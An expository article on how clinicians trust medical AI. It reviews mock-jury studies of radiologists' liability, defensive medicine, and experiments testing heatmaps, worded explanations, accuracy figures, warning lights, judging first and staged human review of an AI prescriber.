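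Jurors see an unrepresentative case. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only 10 show a real bleed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 90 flags and wrongly dismisses one has done well, but only the patient whose bleed was missed has reason to sue, and the jury never hears about the other 90. Hindsight makes this worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it.

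### Error rates and second readings

Fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, jurors were given its false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong (1 − PPV). When the AI had also missed the bleed, they were given its false omission rate, the share of all-clear results that are wrong, and support for the plaintiff fell from half to a third.

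Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. If so, citing the AI's error rate will probably become a weaker defence as AI improves. A radiologist has a good explanation for ignoring a program whose flags are wrong nine times in ten, but if only one flag in ten were wrong, telling the jury so would help the plaintiff.

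Jurors were also less likely to fault a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a follow-up study in *Nature Health*, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about the same brain bleed case. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist dismissed the flag. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

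If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points. The 53% figure is close to that for a radiologist who had no AI, which suggests that a second reading removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The patient's outcome was the same, so jurors seem to have been judging how careful the radiologist was. That is reasonable, since negligence is a matter of care and even a careful doctor can be wrong.

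Reading every scan twice takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy AI. In *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an interview with the *American Journal of Managed Care* (AJMC), Bernstein says each practice has to settle this trade-off for itself. Researchers don't know whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality, according to AJMC's report on the study (2026).

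### How far to trust a mock jury

Earlier experiments give a less consistent picture. Pezzo and Pezzo described a harmful medical error to 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates. Both groups blamed doctors less when they had followed an aid. Doctors who overruled the aid got about as much blame as those who had none.

In the most realistic test, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, 2006) sent a filmed trial on DVD to 1,000 jury-eligible American adults, and 655 returned usable answers. The doctor in the film had to decide whether to operate for suspected appendicitis. In some versions he used the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results, and either followed or defied it. The patient came to harm in every version.

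This conference report concluded that jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who defied a high score. The full paper, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), concluded instead that using the aid had no influence on the verdict. Jurors mainly cared whether the decision fitted the symptoms. A doctor who defies a high score is also refusing to operate on someone with many signs of appendicitis, and jurors may object to that with or without a score. In both reports, jurors who found the doctor liable wanted a harsher punishment if he had defied the aid.

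The newer studies may have found a stronger effect on verdicts because people expect more of AI than of a points score. The evidence also differs, because an Alvarado score only summarises symptoms the jury already knows about, whereas an AI that flags a bleed has apparently detected something the doctor did not. The effect may instead depend on the format, since the AI's flag stands out more in a short written case than in a film of a whole trial.

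None of these experiments reproduces a real trial. Real jurors deliberate together after hearing lawyers and expert witnesses from both sides, who would argue about what the error rate means and whether it applies to this hospital. Most malpractice cases also settle before reaching a jury. The percentages therefore poorly predict how often radiologists will lose. The differences between versions are more informative, and they could affect settlements too, because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

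*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that, according to experts, there are so far few established court precedents on how AI changes liability in fields like radiology. It also describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death, in which the developer of software that screens for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

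Most legal experts still hold the clinician responsible when AI only assists, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. The review adds that if AI becomes part of the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would normally do, doctors could become liable for ignoring it.

### Why another scan is safest for the doctor

Doctors can start protecting themselves before the legal rules are settled. In *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care*, a London general practitioner describes getting cancer risks from a program called C the Signs and wondering whether to order a blood test and an ultrasound for ovarian cancer: "Do I need to do everything that they've told me to do?" Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* similarly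 worried about legal risk if their assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from an AI's recommendation.

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to avoid being sued. To see how a false alarm can lead to it, suppose an AI flags a bright spot on a brain scan as a bleed. The radiologist recognises it as a harmless calcium deposit, and is wrong about such spots once in 500 cases. A repeat scan costs $400, including the patient's time and worry, and catching a missed bleed is worth $100,000 to the patient. (All the numbers in this example are invented, except the shares of jurors.) For 1,000 such patients:

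Cost of repeat scans: 1,000 × $400 = $400,000

Benefit of repeat scans: 2 × $100,000 = $200,000

The patients as a group would be better off without the scans. The radiologist faces different costs. Suppose one in four patients with a missed bleed sues, and losing a lawsuit costs the radiologist $200,000 in money, time and reputation. The expected cost of not ordering the scan is then:

1/500 × 1/4 × chance of losing × $200,000 = $100 × chance of losing

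Using the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient as the chance of losing gives:

| | Chance of losing | Expected cost to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | $56 |
| AI flag, one reading | 73% | $73 |
| AI flag, two readings | 53% | $53 |

If the radiologist would pay $60 to avoid the extra work of ordering a scan, ordering one is worthwhile only in the second row. The AI's flag is the reason for that scan, although the radiologist is just as sure as before that the flag is wrong. Many radiologists would find ordering a scan less trouble than that, and might order one in all three situations. In that case the AI adds to the waste mainly by raising more false alarms, each of which the radiologist has to respond to. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could later find them.

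Ordering another scan is sometimes worthwhile. If the radiologist were wrong about such spots more than once in 250 cases, the benefit to patients would exceed the cost, and a flag from an accurate AI can be a good reason to doubt one's first reading. But when the flag adds little, the radiologist's own risk still favors ordering a scan that isn't worth its cost.

A researcher who saw only the radiologist's decisions would probably call this automation bias. It is over-reliance, but the radiologist may know exactly how reliable the AI is, so their trust could be perfectly calibrated.

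### Who should bear the blame

In 2025 Johns Hopkins researchers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that too much responsibility shifts to doctors because people see them as in control of the technology. According to Bettelheim, they noted that people consistently viewed doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, wants to change this. In October 2026 it presented a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make the customer pay if someone sues the vendor.

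In November the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. If an organisation requires doctors to use an AI product and the product's errors cause harm, the AMA wants the organisation or the vendor to be responsible. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

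Part of the AMA's case is strong, though it has an obvious interest in protecting its members. In its example, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check it. Holding the doctor liable for that error would do little to prevent the next one, while the developer or the hospital could fix the cause. Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

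A liability shield could also make over-reliance worse, depending on how legislators write it. If it protected doctors who followed the AI but not those who overruled it for good reasons, a radiologist would have even more reason to order the extra scan. Half of the mock jurors held the radiologist liable for a bleed that the AI had also missed. If the shield fully protected radiologists in such cases, they would risk less by accepting the AI's all-clear without a careful look, and experienced mammogram readers already tend to miss cancers that the AI has not marked.

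The proposal on disclosure has fewer drawbacks. A radiologist who had correctly dismissed 90 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real bleed could show the jury how often the AI's flags are wrong, if the vendor had published that rate and it was also accurate at that hospital.

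## Attempts to correct clinicians' trust

A published error rate for an AI's flags could help a radiologist in court and might also help them decide which flags to dismiss. Researchers and regulators have suggested other ways to correct misplaced trust, such as explaining the AI's advice or asking doctors to commit to an opinion before seeing that advice.

The important effect of a remedy is on the cases where only the doctor or only the algorithm is right. In the earlier example of 100 patients, only the doctor was right in 10 cases and only the algorithm in 20. A remedy helps the doctor tell good advice from bad only if it makes the doctor follow the algorithm in more of those 20 cases without also doing so in more of the 10 where it was wrong. To show this, a study has to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

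### Heatmaps

Regulators have relied heavily on explanations. For example, the FDA's exemption for decision-support software requires that professionals be able to review the basis for each recommendation. This assumes that a doctor who sees bad reasons will reject the advice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption with models they had deliberately biased. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour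 the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). Another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat (Axios, *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these flaws to be obvious.

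Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The models changed it as follows:

| | No heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions that the patients did not have. Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the loss, but they did not eliminate it.

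A heatmap shows which parts of an image a model relied on, but not what it concluded from them. A clinician who sees highlighted bones has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age. A heatmap that highlights the right part of the lung is not very reassuring, because the model may have misread what is there. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

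### Explanations in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to follow than a heatmap. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw an AI's predictions, which were right for ten of the photographs, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by a language model.

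| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Explanation in words | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Each step down the table brings a larger gain and a larger loss, as if people were simply following the AI more. Compared with the prediction alone, an explanation in words was worth another 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. For an AI that is right a share *a* of the time, the net benefit of the explanation is:

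4.8 × *a* − 6.5 × (1 − *a*)

With ten right answers out of 12, this comes to about 2.9 points. It would be negative for an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. The explanations raised average accuracy because the AI was usually right, and anything else that made people defer to it more could have done the same.

One reason is that the explanations were written to support predictions a separate image model had already made. When that model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, the language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so this sounded convincing to someone who did not know how often harmless moles are asymmetrical.

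Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found a similar pattern among 257 medical students in China. The students chose between five drugs for each of 15 patients by dividing 100 points among the options, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. Explanations added 6.3 percentage points to their accuracy when the advice was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. The average effect was therefore:

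0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

The researchers also used how far the explained advice changed the students' answers to infer how reliable the students thought it was. The inferred reliability was 88% for correct advice and 79% for incorrect advice. The students could tell the two apart to some extent, but they trusted even the incorrect advice more than the model's overall accuracy justified.

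Explanations did the most harm to capable students who were unsure of themselves. The explanations raised these students' accuracy by only 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. These students often started with the correct answer but lacked the confidence to keep it.

Khanna and colleagues suggest giving explanations selectively, for example only when the AI is very confident or only to less capable users. They estimate that the best such policy would be worth $2.59 billion a year worldwide, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining everything. The estimate is a projection from one experiment with students, none of whom received explanations selectively.

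### Explanations that a reader can check

In the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. With the AI, the share whose first diagnosis was right rose from 11.5% to about 33%. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient to the AI's errors.

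The conclusion may be right, but the doctors were correct only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that the AI could have changed to wrong ones. Each doctor saw about 2.5 images that the AI got wrong. If they did as well on those as on the others, the 153 doctors together had only about 44 such answers. A comparison with 320 medical students is more persuasive, because the students did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the doctors did.

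The doctors gained 17.7 points with a worded explanation and 25.8 points with the prediction alone. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but this difference could easily be due to chance. One apparent advantage of worded explanations was that doctors who received them were more confident when right than when wrong, whereas doctors without AI were about equally confident either way.

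In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu said that an expert can judge an explanation against existing knowledge, while someone with less experience may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Suppose an AI gives the right answer for 80 of 100 patients, and its explanations sound convincing for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Of the 90 convincing explanations, 72 support a right answer. That is 80%, the same as the AI's overall accuracy, so how convincing an explanation sounds doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

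Now suppose the reader checks each explanation against the patient's record and finds a factual mistake in the explanations for 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 4 of the 80 right ones. Of the 16 answers whose explanations contain a mistake, 12 (75%) are wrong. Of the other 84, 8 (about 10%) are wrong. By rejecting only the answers whose explanations contain a mistake, the reader can avoid most of the bad advice and still follow most of the good advice.

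How much a reader can check depends on both the explanation and the reader. Anyone can look up whether a patient had a fever, but judging whether a drug suits a patient with kidney disease takes training. If the explanation is that a mole has an irregular border, checking it means judging the border, which is most of the original task.

The radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested whether a more detailed explanation is easier to check. Its 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 patients either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), much more than the other two formats. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation itself was correct:

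| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a brief answer, so the reasoning seems mainly to have made them accept more of the good advice. The paper argues instead that the reasoning helped them spot errors, which does fit the comparison with the list. The list may have made radiologists feel that they had considered every possibility.

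Some of the benefit also came from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed one more patient correctly when it reasoned step by step than when it answered briefly. Among patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison excluded some cases where advice could have made the most difference, and the advantage persisted in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. The format may well help, but confirming that would take a larger study that presents the same diagnoses, right and wrong, in every format.

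### Accuracy figures and warning lights

Doctors who know how often an AI is correct might trust it about the right amount. Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026), in *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, tested this with 83 doctors training in general practice. The residents classified 50 photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, then saw a suggestion and could change their answer. For half of the photographs, the researchers described the AI as more accurate, and for the other half as less accurate, although the suggestions were equally good in both halves.

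The description had no detectable effect on the residents' accuracy or on how much they relied on the suggestions. It did affect their confidence, which averaged 6.81 out of 10 before advice, 7.05 after advice from the "more accurate" AI and 6.89 after advice from the other AI. The description was false, so the residents were right not to act on it, but a true one might not have changed their decisions either.

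Even if doctors take a single accuracy figure into account, it can only raise or lower their overall trust in an algorithm. The figure is the same for every patient, so it doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. A warning that varies from patient to patient could help doctors spot those errors.

Qazi's team in Lahore tried both in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the team's earlier trial, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the doctors saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a number and a traffic light showing the average accuracy rating that three language models from different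 families had given the recommendation.

Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light only together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because it could distinguish the flawed recommendations from the sound ones and because accuracy figures alone helped the GP residents so little.

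An overall score also does not show whether the doctors became better at telling good advice from bad. The whole gain may have come from the three flawed cases, at about 15 points each. Or the doctors may have gained more than that on the flawed cases but lost points on the sound ones by becoming too suspicious.

The traffic light will probably work less well in a clinic. The researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When a language model errs on its own, models trained on similar text may err with it and show a green light. Errors will also be much rarer than one in two. Suppose a red light appears for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones (these figures are invented). Out of 100 recommendations:

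| | 50 are wrong | 5 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights for wrong recommendations | 40 | 4 |
| Red lights for right recommendations | 5 | 9.5 |
| Share of red lights that are correct | 89% | 30% |

Doctors might soon learn to ignore a warning that is usually false, as they do with sepsis alarms. But a 30% chance of error is six times the average, so a red light could be a good reason to spend another minute on the case.

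Showing an AI's uncertainty about each answer does not necessarily stop persuasive explanations from misleading people. Khanna and colleagues showed some students a single drug recommended by an AI, and others two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the first group and 6.6 in the second. The explanation may have removed doubt that the probabilities had rightly raised.

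### Judging first

Several of these researchers recommend that doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing half of their participants the AI's suggestion from the start and the other half only after they had formed their own opinion. Final accuracy was the same either way, for both lay people and doctors.

The researchers did find signs of more deference when the AI came first. The share of doctors classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher if the suggestion came with a worded explanation. Among lay people it was about 8 points higher on average, which could be chance. But the researchers classed people as deferential if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. That includes people who would have got those images wrong without the AI, so the measure partly reflects a lack of skill.

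Bad advice can still mislead people who judge first. All of the students tested by Khanna and colleagues committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and wrong explanations still misled them. The GP residents, who also judged first, had a modest ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Their odds of switching to the AI's answer were about twice as high when it was right as when it was wrong. For example, if they switched for 20% of wrong suggestions, they would have switched for about 33% of right ones.

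Doctors can also become too attached to their own first opinion. The radiology paper cites research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues likewise did at least as well when the language model answered first as when it answered second.

The best argument for having the doctor judge before seeing the AI's answer is that it shows where the two disagree. Suppose the question about the same 100 patients is yes or no, so that when both are wrong they give the same answer. The doctor and the AI agree on 70 patients and are right about 60 of them, or 86%. For the 30 they disagree on, the doctor can order another test or ask a colleague. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first and always adopts it will be right about 80 patients, but won't know which 30 to check again.

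This helps only if someone acts on the disagreements. A doctor who always kept the first answer would gain nothing from the AI.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors might also learn from experience when an algorithm is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments that made such learning unusually easy. The 223 physicians, who averaged more than ten years' experience, each saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

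The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for patients with each label, from 0 to 100.

| | Share treated | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
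|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "high" label | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "low" label | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high" label | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low" label | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels and still believed in them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, the average doctor left untreated about 13 of the 30 patients labeled "low", and six or seven of those 13 would have recovered only with the drug.

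The doctors' own choices helped to hide the error. From the shares above, an average doctor in the first experiment would have seen roughly this:

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "High" label | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| "Low" label | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 |

About 20 patients with the "high" label recovered, but only about 15 with the "low" label did. This gap arose because the doctor had treated more patients with the "high" label, yet it would make the AI seem right. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare only treated patients, of whom 70% recovered in both groups. This is a small self-fulfilling prophecy like the ones that can occur in intensive care.

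In the second experiment, the doctors instead needed to compare treated patients with untreated ones. Even without an AI, people often conclude that a treatment worked because patients recovered after it, especially when most would have recovered anyway. The average rating of 47.2 for patients whom the AI had labelled unlikely to benefit suggests that much of the error did not come from trusting the AI.

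Other features of the experiments make it hard to call this automation bias. The doctors knew nothing about the disease beyond what they were told, so they had reason to start by believing the labels. No group received the same labels from a human expert. In the first experiment, doctors who thought the AI more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI in general, did not follow the labels more closely. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier study by the same researchers.

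Doctors get weaker evidence than this in ordinary practice. They may wait months to learn a patient's outcome, or never learn it because the patient went elsewhere. Their patients differ in age, other illnesses and other treatments, and cases of the same disease may be weeks apart. Doctors also have to remember what the algorithm recommended each time.

Chance also makes it hard for doctors to judge an algorithm from their own cases. Suppose a drug helps 70% of patients with one label and 50% of those with another. Researchers would need about 90 treated patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A doctor who treats one such patient a week would need about three and a half years to see that many. A hospital can collect the cases much sooner by pooling its doctors' records, which is one reason to test algorithms locally rather than wait for doctors to notice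 a problem.

### Loosening oversight in stages

A health authority can also limit what an AI may do until it has built up a record. In a hypothetical pilot, an AI issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

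This staged review bases trust on evidence of how one AI performs one task, which is more relevant than a benchmark score. The first stage can also prevent harm, because the physician sees each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, the review can find a mistake only after the patient has the prescription.

How much the reviews can detect depends on how common errors are. If the AI makes a serious error for a share *p* of patients and the physician recognises every one, the chance of finding at least one error among *n* patients is:

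1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Serious errors | Found within 100 patients | Found within 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 patients | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 patients | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000, and the physician recognises half | 5% | 22% |

The pilot should therefore reveal common errors quickly, but it could easily reach the third stage without anyone seeing an error that affects one patient in 1,000. Even if no errors appeared in 500 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 170. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild, but it would not be for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

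The last row of the table matters because the physician judges a prescription that the AI has already chosen. After several dozen sensible prescriptions in a row, a physician may start approving them without much thought, as radiologists may do with an AI that is nearly always right. The organisers could measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the first stage and counting how many the physicians stop.

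Some errors would escape even an attentive reviewer. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant and the AI does not ask, the prescription may look fine to the reviewer. Reviewing prescriptions also does not show whether the patients' skin improved, or whether they would have done better with an ordinary appointment. An AI that performed well for 500 patients might do worse after a software update or with a different group of patients. The weekly sample could detect this if it is large enough.

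### More trust or better trust

Much of the research on these remedies still does not distinguish between changing how much clinicians trust algorithms and improving their judgment of when to trust them. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) screened 5,850 articles and found 45 relevant studies of what clinicians think of AI advice, whether they accept it and how well they perform with it. Explanations could increase trust, including trust in wrong recommendations. Experienced clinicians seemed to gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, although the findings were not consistent across studies.

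The review also found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its advice, unlike in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that the doctors in that experiment had only the AI's labels to work from, so even sceptics had little choice but to start with them.

Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers study "appropriate trust" rather than simply try to increase trust. Trust is appropriate when clinicians rely on advice only if the advice deserves it. A hospital could apply the same standard when it buys an AI. If a vendor reports that explanations raised the share of recommendations doctors accept from 60% to 75%, the hospital would also need to know how many of the additional accepted recommendations were wrong.
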